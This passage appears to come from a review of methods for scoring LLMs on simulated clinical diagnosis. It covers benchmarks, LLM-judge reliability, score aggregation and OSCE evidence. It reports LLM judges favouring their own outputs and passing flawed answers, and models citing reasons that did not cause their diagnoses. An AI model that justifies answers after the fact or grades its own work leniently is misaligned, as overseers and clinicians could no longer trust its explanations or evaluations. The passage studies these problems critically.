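A requirement to cite three true facts is also easy to meet. The hasty doctor who diagnosed Joseph Shorr's heart attack could cite chest pressure, left arm pain and sweating. Shorr reported all three, and they support the diagnosis, so the consultation would count as correct and fully supported, even though the doctor never looked for evidence against an aortic dissection. To detect premature closure, the examiner would also have to ask for evidence against the most dangerous alternative.

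### Grading the steps of an argument

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) assess a model's written reasoning step by step in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 957 diagnosis cases from published reports and 496 treatment cases. GPT-4o classifies each step as restating a fact from the case, repeating an earlier conclusion, adding nothing relevant, or contributing something new. Only steps that contribute something new count as effective.

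GPT-4o then searches the web for medical information about each effective step and decides whether the step is correct. It also breaks the reasoning in the original case report into steps and looks for each one in the model's answer. This gives three measures:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{effective steps}}{\text{all steps}} \qquad \text{factuality} = \frac{\text{correct effective steps}}{\text{effective steps}}$$

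$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{steps from the case report found in the answer}}{\text{all steps in the case report}}$$

Suppose a model explains Lund's diagnosis in ten steps. Two only restate her symptoms and one repeats an earlier conclusion, so seven steps are effective and the explanation's efficiency is 70%. If six of the seven effective steps are medically correct, its factuality is 86%. If her doctors' report contains five steps and the model mentions four of them, its completeness is 80%.

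The team tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025. These are their results with the full case:

| Model | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 95.0% | 78.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95.9% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen QwQ | 71.2% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 92.8% | 96.8% | 75.1% | 84.4% |
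| o3-mini | 94.3% | 94.9% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Reasoning quality is less closely related to accuracy here than in ClinDEF. Qwen QwQ had by far the lowest efficiency and factuality, but it diagnosed about as many cases correctly as Baichuan-M1 and o3-mini. A doctor checking QwQ's reasoning would have read through more repetition and found more errors.

Each measure can score a step wrongly. Factuality depends on whether a step agrees with medical knowledge, so "a sore calf can be a sign of a clot" would count as correct even if the patient's calves were fine. ROUNDS-Bench's check against the dialogue is meant to catch that kind of error. Under the efficiency measure, a step that only restates a symptom counts as waste, although a doctor checking the diagnosis may want to see which symptoms it is based on.

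Completeness depends on what the original authors chose to write down after they knew the diagnosis, so a model that reaches the right disease by a different valid route loses marks. Completeness also depends on which text GPT-4o grades. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of "thinking" before its answer, and its completeness was 78.3% for the answer but 90.8% for the thinking. The thinking was less efficient, at 89.7%. Models whose thinking is hidden can be graded only on the answer, so Qiu and colleagues use the answer when comparing models.

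Missing information also lowers completeness. In another version of the test, models had one chance to request examinations before making a diagnosis. O3-mini's completeness fell from 75.4% to 50.9%, and its accuracy from 83.9% to 65.0%. A model can't interpret a biopsy it never requested, so a low completeness score in an interactive test may come from poor information-gathering rather than poor reasoning.

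### Criteria for each patient

ClinDEF's rubric is the same for every patient. A question about allergies earns 2 points whether the patient has a dislocated lens or a rash after taking penicillin. Senior physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 399 of the 2,257 patients in DiagBench, a later benchmark from *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). There are 3,318 criteria, about eight per patient, each with points that reflect its importance.

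The criteria include which examinations should come first and which diseases the doctor has to rule out. For Lund, physicians might assign 10 points to a scan of the lung arteries, 4 to asking about her legs and 6 to ruling out a heart attack. The model that diagnosed her in six turns would earn 14 of those 20 points, or 70%. GPT-4o reads the consultation and marks which criteria the model has met.

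The team used the benchmark to test DiagAgent, a model they had trained to order tests and make diagnoses. On patients from three sources that they had not used in training, it compared with Claude Sonnet 4 as follows:

| Measure | DiagAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 63.8% | 60.1% | 3.7 |
| Physicians' criteria | 50.3% | 39.1% | 11.2 |

The gap is three times as large on the physicians' criteria as on accuracy. This suggests that the models investigate differently in ways that the criteria measure but accuracy mostly doesn't. The comparison is inexact because the accuracy figures cover all the patients from those sources and the criteria cover only some of them.

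DiagAgent also had an advantage because its training rewarded it for requesting relevant examinations, which is much of what the physicians' criteria cover. Another advantage was that it had trained with DiagGym, the model that generated plausible test results for each patient in the evaluation. Its lead on the criteria is good evidence that training can improve a model's choice of tests, but weaker evidence about how DiagAgent would compare with Claude in a hospital.

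Scores on such criteria are hard to compare between groups of patients. DiagAgent's accuracy on emergency and intensive-care patients was 62.6%, almost the same as on the other sources, but it met only 32.9% of the weighted criteria, compared with 50.3% on the other sources. It may have investigated those patients less well, or the physicians may have written more demanding criteria for them.

Criteria for individual patients are more relevant than a general rubric, but a physician has to write them for every patient added to this part of DiagBench. ClinDEF can generate a new patient at any time and apply its general rubric immediately.

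### When reasoning and diagnosis scores agree

The best evidence that a separate reasoning score may add little comes from a South African hospital. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten models the records of 300 patients, including scans and laboratory results. Pairs of senior specialists had already reviewed each record and written a diagnosis and their reasons. Three language models then compared the tested models' answers with the specialists' answers, scoring both the diagnosis and the reasoning from 1 to 5.

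The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 across individual answers and never differed by three or more points, so no answer received top marks for reasoning and 2 or less for diagnosis. (Bassett and colleagues count 3,033 answers, although ten models and 300 patients could produce at most 3,000.)

However, the diagnosis and reasoning scores were not interchangeable. Bassett and colleagues also used entropy to calculate that knowing one score removes about 41% of the uncertainty about the other, so small differences between them must be common. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third of ten for diagnosis but sixth for reasoning.

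A model could score highly on both diagnosis and reasoning by recognising a familiar combination of symptoms, naming the disease, and then writing the explanation a textbook would give for it. The close connection between the two scores therefore doesn't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although Bassett and colleagues conclude that it does.

The scoring method may also have produced some of the agreement. The same three models scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, and they judged reasoning by how well it matched the specialists' account of the illness. An answer that diagnoses pneumonia can hardly match an account of an embolism, however careful its reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the scorers saw the specialists' reasoning. If they saw only the specialists' diagnosis, they had little else to compare the reasoning with, and the two scores would be bound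 to agree.

These patients' records were complete, so the models did not have to ask questions or choose tests, and the reasoning score measured how well they explained a finished case. ClinDEF's evidence chain measures something similar and also follows accuracy closely, while its history score does not. DiagBench's criteria, which concern the choice and order of tests, separated two models with similar accuracy. These results suggest that scoring a model's explanation adds little to a ranking by accuracy, and that scoring how it investigates a case can add more.

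An explanation can still be worth grading for other reasons. A doctor deciding whether to trust a particular diagnosis can check the reasoning for errors, even though they can't look up whether the diagnosis is correct.

### Combining scores

A benchmark with several scores usually also reports a total, and the ranking can depend on how the designers calculate that total. Bassett and colleagues use two totals. One gives 30% each to diagnosis, reasoning and patient safety, and 10% to the differential diagnosis. The other leaves out reasoning, because the hospital's own doctors had not recorded theirs, and gives 40% each to diagnosis and safety and 20% to the differential. GPT-5.1 comes first on both, but Gemini 3 Pro is second when reasoning is included and Gemini 2.5 Pro is second when it is not.

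ClinDEF's winner also depends on the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5-mini by half a point on the DQS. If all seven dimensions counted equally, GPT-5-mini would lead by 65.4% to 64.1%, because uncertainty would count for more and correctness for less. Both leads are too small to mean much, which the ranking alone does not show.

Adding up scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. In ClinDEF, a model can gain 8 points by taking a complete history and lose the same number by leaving every alternative disease off an otherwise good differential. The omission could be worse for the patient, however, because it could leave a dissection undetected.

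Designers can prevent such trade-offs by requiring several things at once. Fully supported accuracy, for example, requires both the diagnosis and its evidence. The more requirements they add, the more often a small lapse makes an otherwise good consultation fail, as happened to most models in KlinikeBench. A reasonable compromise is to require only what matters most for safety and report everything else separately.

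Another approach combines the scores geometrically. PrIME-LLM, a measure published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, uses the area of a polygon on a radar chart, which has one axis for each score, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Marking each score on its axis and joining the marks forms the polygon, so higher scores give a larger area.

Between each pair of neighbouring axes is a triangle whose area depends on the product of the two scores. As a share of the largest possible polygon, the total area for $n$ scores between 0 and 1 is

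$$\text{relative area} = \frac{s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3 + \dots + s_n s_1}{n}$$

The formula multiplies only neighbouring scores, so the result can change when the designers put the axes in a different order. Suppose a model has two scores of 1 and three of 0.5:

| Order of the scores | Sum of the products | Relative area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.50 |
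| 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.25 | 0.45 |

The model performs equally well in both rows. The difference in relative area can be much larger when some scores are very low. With three scores of 1 and two of 0, the relative area is 0.40 if the zeros are neighbours and 0.20 if they are not.

Area also makes middling scores look worse. A model that scores 0.7 on everything has a relative area of 0.49. Taking the square root brings this back to 0.7, but the two axis orders in the table would still give different results, 0.71 and 0.67. Anyone comparing radar-chart scores from two studies therefore needs to know the order of the axes and whether the researchers rescaled the area.

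Averaging the area over every possible order would remove the effect of the order, and gives 0.475 for the model in the table. An ordinary average of the scores is simpler and gives 0.70 in any order. If the researchers publish the separate scores, readers can recalculate the average with their own weights.

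## Whether the graders and the stated reasoning can be trusted

Suppose a model diagnoses Maria Lund's embolism and scores 18 out of 20 for its evidence chain. That score could be misleading in two ways. The *LLM judge*, the language model that grades the consultation, may have overrated the model's notes. Or it may have graded them correctly, but the reasons in them may have had no effect on the diagnosis. Comparing the judge's marks with doctors' marks can reveal the first problem but not the second, because the doctors read the same notes.

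### ClinDEF's five judges

ClinDEF uses five models as judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and discards the highest and lowest of their marks. Tang and colleagues chose judges that were not among the tested models, because language models tend to overrate their own output.

Dropping the highest mark only partly corrects for bias among the judges. Nine of the 15 tested models share a developer with a judge, while the other six come from Alibaba and Meta. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a judge may miss errors that other models in its family also fail to recognise. If only GPT-5.1 overrates OpenAI's models, dropping the highest mark removes most of the effect. But if several judges overrate long, orderly notes, dropping one mark makes little difference.

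To check the panel of judges, Tang and colleagues had two physicians and a doctoral student with clinical training mark consultations under the same instructions. The judges' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.80 to 0.87 (Pearson) and 0.81 to 0.86 (Spearman). The experts completed 450 reviews within two days. If they shared the work equally and worked eight-hour days, each marked about 75 consultations a day on seven dimensions, spending about six minutes on each. Tang and colleagues do not report how well the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to judge how good a correlation of 0.80 is.

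A high correlation also doesn't show that a judge's marks are at the right level. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the experts' and the judge's scores for consultation $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. Subtracting each marker's own average removes any overall leniency, and the denominator removes differences in spread. Both of the judges in this invented example therefore have a perfect correlation with the experts:

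| Consultation | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 80 |
| 2 | 55 | 70 | 83 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | 86 |
| 4 | 85 | 100 | 89 |
| **Average** | **62.5** | **77.5** | **84.5** |

With a pass mark of 60, the experts would fail two consultations, Judge A one and Judge B none.

If the judges were equally lenient or strict with every model, the order of the models wouldn't change, so ClinDEF's ranking could still be right. But Tang and colleagues also conclude from the low marks for history and uncertainty that models are deficient in both. Strict judging could distort that conclusion because it depends on how high the marks are, and the judges' prompt explicitly forbids lenient interpretation. Comparing the judges' average marks with the experts' would show whether the judges were too strict, but Tang and colleagues report only correlations.

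They also don't give correlations for each of the seven dimensions. Agreement on the total score could come mostly from correctness, which is worth 30 points and is easy to mark when the correct answer is provided. Suppose correctness accounts for 80% of the variance in the experts' totals. A judge that copied their correctness marks and gave random marks with the same spread for everything else would have totals that correlate with theirs at about 0.80.

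### Checking each part separately

Yao and colleagues checked each part of the consultation separately in MedQA-CS. They report both Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of answers that two markers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Part | GPT-4 and experts, Pearson | GPT-4 and experts, Kendall | Between two experts, Kendall |
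|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Physical examination | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.54–0.90 |
| Closure | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.73–0.82 |

For physical examination, GPT-4 and the experts put only about 77% of pairs of answers in the same order (a tau of 0.53), compared with 50% for guessing. Their Pearson correlation was 0.92, but a few very poor answers can raise that figure a lot because almost any marker gives them low marks. Two of the three pairs of experts also had a tau of about 0.55, so the answers may have been hard to rank.

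The choice of correlation measure can change which judge looks best. On closure, GPT-4o had a much higher Pearson correlation with the experts than GPT-4 (0.76 versus 0.47) but a lower tau (0.37 versus 0.47). The experts seem to have marked only about ten cases, so none of these figures is precise.

Some parts are also harder to mark than others. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, correlated with the experts' marks at 0.86 for information gathering, almost as well as GPT-4, but at only 0.03 for differential diagnosis. Yao and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-4's marking. It reached a correlation of 0.93 on both information gathering and physical examination but stayed below 0.3 on diagnosis. Good agreement on parts marked by matching a list is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess a diagnostic argument.

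*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria and combining the judges helped little. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) report a more informative check in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Their benchmark, OncoRounds, has 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Five copies of GPT-5 mini vote on whether each diagnosis and treatment is correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 1,007 items, the vote agreed well with a haematologist's marks (a weighted kappa of 0.804). The vote was stricter than the haematologist on 10.7% of items and more lenient on 7.1%, so it was slightly harsh overall, which a correlation would not have shown. However, the haematologist had also written the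 cases, and an outside expert might have agreed less.

### Judges that also compete

In DiagTrace, an LLM judge scored four qualities of each interaction from 1 to 5, and the results barely separate the models:

| Score | Lowest of four models | Highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.75 | 4.85 |
| Validity | 4.78 | 4.87 |
| Coherence | 4.79 | 4.92 |
| Utility | 4.11 | 4.29 |

The gap in factuality is 2.5% of the scale, while the models' coverage of the weighted categories ranged from 52.5% to 67.2%. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest coverage but scored at least 4.81 for factuality, validity and coherence.

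Wang and colleagues had people check the events taken from the reports, but not the judge's marks, so we can't tell whether the marks were high because the models were nearly perfect or because the judge was lenient. The models may have made few factual errors, since they already knew the diagnosis and got their facts from a published report.

The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, which also built the benchmark, supplied the replies and was one of the four models tested. It gave Kimi K2.5 the highest average on all four scores, so blatant favouritism towards itself is unlikely, but smaller distortions could matter when the scores are this close.

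ROUNDS-Bench has the same overlap, since DeepSeek-v3 is both its judge and one of the 15 models it tests. Zhan and colleagues argue that they limited any bias by hiding the models' names and using fixed prompts. However, a judge could still favour a familiar writing style without knowing which model produced it. Fixed prompts and settings make the judge's marks more consistent, but they don't correct its mistakes. Zhan and colleagues praise DeepSeek-v3 for the quality of its evidence, and a second judge should confirm that finding before anyone relies on it. They acknowledge that the grading needs further validation by clinicians.

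Newer judges also have this weakness. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compares how specialists and three recent models rank AI tools. Average agreement with the specialists (tau) was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining several judges gave −0.07, worse than two of the three on their own. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the rest of the order. The task was to compare answers to clinical questions, so these figures don't carry over to ClinDEF's panel, but they show that using several strong judges doesn't guarantee agreement with doctors.

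### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can spot poor reasoning in a well-written answer. The researchers chose 40 published cases of rare conditions and prepared each in five versions. The first was the full text, and the second left out the name of the diagnosis. The third also left out the strongest clue, and the fourth the two strongest. The fifth removed or generalised most of the important clues.

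Two models, GPT-4o-mini and a small medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1, wrote out their reasoning and a diagnosis for all 200 versions. A panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns marked the answers on seven dimensions, including diagnostic precision, differential reasoning and communication. Two people marked each answer, for a total of 5,600 marks (200 versions × 2 models × 7 dimensions × 2 markers).

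GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95.0% of cases correctly from the full text and 32.5% from the version with the fewest clues. On that version, it scored 0.88 out of 1 for communication but only 0.45 for diagnostic precision. Some of the drop in accuracy is unsurprising, because the full text could contain the name of the disease, and a good doctor might also fail with most of the clues gone. But a good doctor would probably sound less sure, whereas GPT-4o-mini often kept writing confident explanations.

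To test automated grading, Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 failures, which the panel had marked 0.25 or less. They gave four LLM judges each failure along with the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and counted a mark of 0.75 or more as a pass. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 56.7%, Llama 3.1 8B passed 88.7%, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed every one for which it gave a valid mark.

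In one case, a baby had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT-o1 mentioned signs of this in its reasoning but diagnosed a blockage further down, in the first part of the intestine. The human experts scored the diagnosis 0, and automated judges scored it 1.

The breakdown by dimension is more useful than the overall rates. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of failures in differential reasoning. A judge with the answer key can compare two disease names fairly well, but a reasoning score is supposed to measure whether a model weighed the alternatives properly, which is much harder to judge.

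All four judges are small or old, so stronger ones would probably do better. The test also contains only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect result. The study doesn't show how often these judges reject good reasoning.

Ajmal M. and colleagues also report that HuatuoGPT-o1 marked its own answers 0.096 higher than the other judges did, and call this severe self-preference. But HuatuoGPT-o1 passed nearly everything, so it might be lenient with every model's answers. To distinguish the two, one would have to check whether the gap is smaller for other models' answers.

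A judge that looks only at how well a model used its facts can fairly give a high mark to reasoning that led to a wrong diagnosis. In OncoRounds, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the written reasoning of 17 models. The average was 8.22 out of 10, and 91% of the marks reached the threshold for high quality, although the average accuracy of all 32 models in the benchmark was only 56.3%. Braitsch and colleagues point out that reasoning can be coherent at each step and still fail because the model gathered too little information. In the last of three rounds, the models obtained only 26% of the available information.

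The marks may still be too generous. Two of the three highest averages went to Claude models, and a Claude model graded them. One of the researchers reviewed 50 of the 1,008 marks, but the paper gives no figure for how closely the researcher and the grader agreed.

### Did the stated reasons affect the answer?

An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the answer. A model might diagnose Joseph Shorr's heart attack only because exam questions about middle-aged men with chest pain often involve heart attacks. It could then cite his sweating and the pain in his left arm because textbooks do. Both findings are real and support the diagnosis, so a competent judge would give the explanation full marks, but it would not be faithful.

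Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested faithfulness directly. They used 150 MedQA questions and six models, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers the question and lists the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five.
2. The researchers delete one of those concepts from the question and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, they count the concept as a cause of the original answer.
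4. They restore the text and repeat the test with the next concept.

The score is the share of cited concepts that pass:

$$\text{causal faithfulness} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini cited all three findings as evidence for DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but deleting the jaw and palate findings did not. Three of the five concepts it cited passed this test, for a score of 0.60.

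On average, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed. Model averages ranged from 0.13 (MiniMax-M2.5) to 0.33 (a version of DeepSeek-R1). Symptoms passed least often (19.2%) and anatomical findings most often (31.8%). Correct answers had a lower average score than wrong ones (0.212 versus 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

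A finding can matter without being indispensable, so the results don't show that three-quarters of the stated reasons were fake. Suppose a model gives Shorr a 95% chance of a heart attack with all his symptoms and 90% without the sweating. The sweating affected its judgement, but deleting it doesn't change the answer, so the test would count it as unused. A typical case has several clues to the same disease, and the model can lose any one of them and still be right. That could explain why scores were lower for correct answers and for easy questions.

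Random variation causes the opposite error by inflating the faithfulness score. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the medical model OpenBioLLM departed from its usual answer about 27% of the time. Its faithfulness score was 0.28. If its answers varied as much in the deletion test, chance could account for nearly all of that score. A model that switches between two answers is also more likely to be wrong, which may be another reason wrong answers scored higher.

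In the newborn example, two of the three concepts that passed were DiGeorge syndrome and a hormone deficiency it causes. The syndrome doesn't appear in the paper's summary of the question, and the deficiency appears only as an answer option, so it is also unclear what the researchers could have deleted from the case.

Bolla and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural, meaning it shows how answers respond to changes in the text, not what happens inside the model. It is still good reason not to assume that a diagnosis depended on the findings a model cites. A finer test would measure how much each deletion changes the probability of the answer, and compare that with how much the probability varies when the text stays the same.

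Ajmal M. and colleagues looked for a different sign of a gap between the model's reasoning and its answer. In 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers, the correct disease appeared somewhere in its reasoning. But they had prompted the model to list three to five possible diseases, and naming the right one and then choosing another may be an ordinary error of judgement, so this figure is weak evidence about faithfulness.

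### Which scores depend on stated reasons

In ClinDEF, the tested model writes its notes before it acts, so a note can influence the action that follows. But it doesn't necessarily do so, and if the model reasons privately before writing the note, that reasoning may already have determined the action.

Scores based on a model's actions avoid this problem. If a model asked Lund about her legs, the transcript proves that it did, whatever reason it gave. Most of these scores still need a language model to match, label or grade something, so they can suffer from grading errors:

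| Measure | Needs a model to match, label or grade | Depends on stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns or tests | No | No |
| Coverage of a list of findings | Usually, to match questions to findings | No |
| ClinDEF's positive hit rate | Yes, to label replies | No |
| MedConsultBench's information gain | Yes, to estimate probabilities | No |
| ClinDEF's history score | Yes | Very little |
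| ClinDEF's evidence chain score | Yes | Yes |
| ROUNDS-Bench's evidence score | Yes | Yes |

ROUNDS-Bench's evidence score is a partial exception. If the judge accepts only findings from the dialogue, the score shows that the model obtained the evidence, but not that the evidence affected its diagnosis.

Counting actions has a similar gap, because a doctor who asks Shorr how the pain began gets credit even if they ignore the answer. To test whether a model uses the answer, researchers could rerun the consultation from that point, several times with the original reply and several times with Shorr saying that the pain came on suddenly, and see whether the second reply leads the model to investigate a dissection. If it behaves the same way after both replies, the answer did not affect its decision, even if its notes explain well why it asked.

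## What OSCEs with human candidates and examiners show

Medical schools have scored simulated consultations since the 1970s. Researchers have tested how well the scores work by comparing students with practising doctors, marking the same performance by two methods, and checking whether people who do well with one patient also do well with the next. The results bear directly on how to score an AI system.

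### When experience lowers the score

In 1999, Hodges and colleagues reported that experienced family doctors scored lower on OSCE checklists than medical students and residents (qualified doctors still in training), but higher on global (overall) ratings.

A checklist can produce this result because it usually rewards asking about everything. Suppose Joseph Shorr's station has a checklist of 20 questions, eight of which help to distinguish a heart attack from other possible diagnoses. A student works through a memorised routine and asks 16 of the 20, including five of the useful eight. An experienced doctor has two or three diseases in mind within a minute, and so asks all eight useful questions and only two others. The student scores 80% and the doctor 50%. If only the eight useful questions counted, the doctor would score 100% and the student 63%.

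In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, the same team (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) then looked for what experts do differently. They videotaped 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family doctors, each in two 15-minute interviews, and classified everything they said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the family doctors'. The rest included summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy, which a checklist of questions leaves out.

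Most of the differences between the groups were small, though, and only the use of summaries differed by more than chance would explain. Experts plausibly ask fewer and better-chosen questions, but this study classified types of utterance and did not judge how well anyone chose a question. Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to count, but still recommended giving credit for summaries and the order of questions. ClinDEF could not credit summaries, because the model it tests can only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis.

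### Checklists with fewer items

One remedy is to drop the items that don't affect the diagnosis. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tried this with 155 final-year medical students in Chicago. Teachers wrote six cases with checklists of about 20 items each, and four clinicians picked out the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers then scored the same examination with the full checklists and with only the selected items.

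| Measure | Full checklist | Discriminating items only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the standardised patients' marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability over the six cases | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination measures how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones, and internal consistency measures how closely scores on the items correlate. Shortening a test usually makes its scores less consistent, so the rise in consistency from 0.80 to 0.92 suggests that the dropped items mostly added noise. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform such items without thinking, in which case the marks don't reflect clinical reasoning.

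The improvement in the last row is small, however. These figures also describe how well the scores work as measurements, and don't show that the shorter lists identified students who would make better doctors.

ClinDEF's history score resembles the full checklist because it gives marks for the same six parts of a history with every patient. The least accurate model had the highest history score. Benchmarks that already list the findings for each case could copy the Chicago method by asking a few clinicians to pick out the discriminating items, including pertinent negatives. Coverage of those items would then measure diagnostic questioning. Coverage of the full list would still be worth reporting separately, because some of the other questions matter for treatment.

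### Overall ratings by examiners

Global ratings are the other remedy. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, who performed procedures on models at eight stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the first surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Global ratings were also more consistent from station to station, and filling in a checklist first did not make them any better. But these stations tested manual skill, which may be easier to judge at a glance than interviewing skill. A surgeon who recognised a senior resident might also have given a higher rating for that reason.

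Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. In a pooled analysis of 45 studies that used both methods, checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76, and examiners agreed with one another about equally well on each. Global ratings were again more consistent between stations (0.80, compared with 0.69). In another OSCE, which gave internal medicine residents 27 stations in all, only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Those candidates were all trainees, so the result doesn't contradict the 1999 finding about experienced doctors.

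The case for global ratings is weaker for AI tests than for human examinations because it depends on having expert examiners. A language model that gives an overall mark may be responding to fluent writing, and the judges in CLExEval passed many answers that human experts had failed. A short, discriminating checklist is easier for the judge to apply.

### Case specificity

A student who handles Shorr's chest pain well may do badly with a patient who has a rash. Educators call this *case specificity*, meaning that performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another. This is partly because clinical knowledge is uneven, and a student who has just spent two months on a heart ward knows what to ask Shorr.

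The Chicago results show how weak the prediction can be. The generalisability of 0.533 estimates how reliably the six cases together ranked the students, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Spearman–Brown formula relates this to the number of cases:

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Here $R_n$ is the reliability of a test with $n$ cases, and $r$ is the typical correlation between scores on two cases. With six cases and a reliability of 0.533, $r$ is about 0.16. A student's score on one case therefore accounts for less than 3% (0.16²) of the variation in scores on another.

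| Number of cases | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 0.80 |
| 48 | 0.90 |

PLAB 2 has 16 scenarios, so its reliability would be about 0.75 if its cases were like these. With the full checklists, the students would have needed about 24 cases instead of 21 to reach 0.80.

Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, found much the same problem across 39 studies and concluded that overall OSCE scores "are often not very reliable". They used Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the parts of a test rank candidates more consistently. Average alpha was 0.66 between stations and 0.78 between items within a station. In a ten-station examination, an alpha of 0.66 would again imply a correlation of about 0.16 between stations.

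The higher figure within stations can mislead. Twenty items about one patient may agree well because they all depend on whether the candidate recognised that patient's disease. Adding criteria to each case therefore makes a score look precise without showing how the candidate would do with other patients.

Adding examiners doesn't solve the problem either. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, a study of simulated emergencies in children, reports a correlation between raters above 0.9. Most of the variation in scores came from differences between the candidates and from how each candidate handled particular cases. Brannick and colleagues found that a second examiner generally helps, but when examiners already agree this closely, adding a case helps more than adding an examiner. ClinDEF uses five judges for every consultation. Fewer judges and more consultations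 might be a better use of the same budget, provided the remaining judges don't share a bias, since extra consultations wouldn't remove it.

### How many cases an AI test needs

A language model doesn't get tired, so it can easily work through 300 cases. If models differed as much as the Chicago students did, 300 cases would give a reliability of 0.98. Leading models often differ much less than that, so telling them apart takes many more cases.

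When two models take the same cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect their difference in accuracy. If these make up a share $d$ of all $n$ cases, and the models are close, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The table assumes that exactly one of the two models is right in 20% of cases.

| Benchmark | Cases | Margin of error (points) |
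|---|---|---|
| OncoRounds | 20 | 20 |
| KlinikeBench | 333 | 5 |
| ROUNDS-Bench | 468 | 4 |
| ClinDEF | 1,500 | 2 |

On these assumptions, even ClinDEF could not reliably separate its two most accurate models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini, which are 1.2 points apart. A benchmark with 20 cases can detect only very large differences.

The mix of cases matters as well as the number. Testing a model on twenty patients with blood cancer can't show how it would question someone with chest pain, and neither can adding 500 more blood cancer patients. Process scores also need their own checks, because a model's hit rate or coverage may vary more between cases than its accuracy does. One simple check is to split the cases at random into halves and see whether the models rank in the same order on both.

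### AMIE's examination with patient actors

In the AMIE study, an AI system and human doctors took the same OSCE-style examination, with trained actors as patients and specialists as examiners. Tu and colleagues posted the first version in January 2024. An expanded version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

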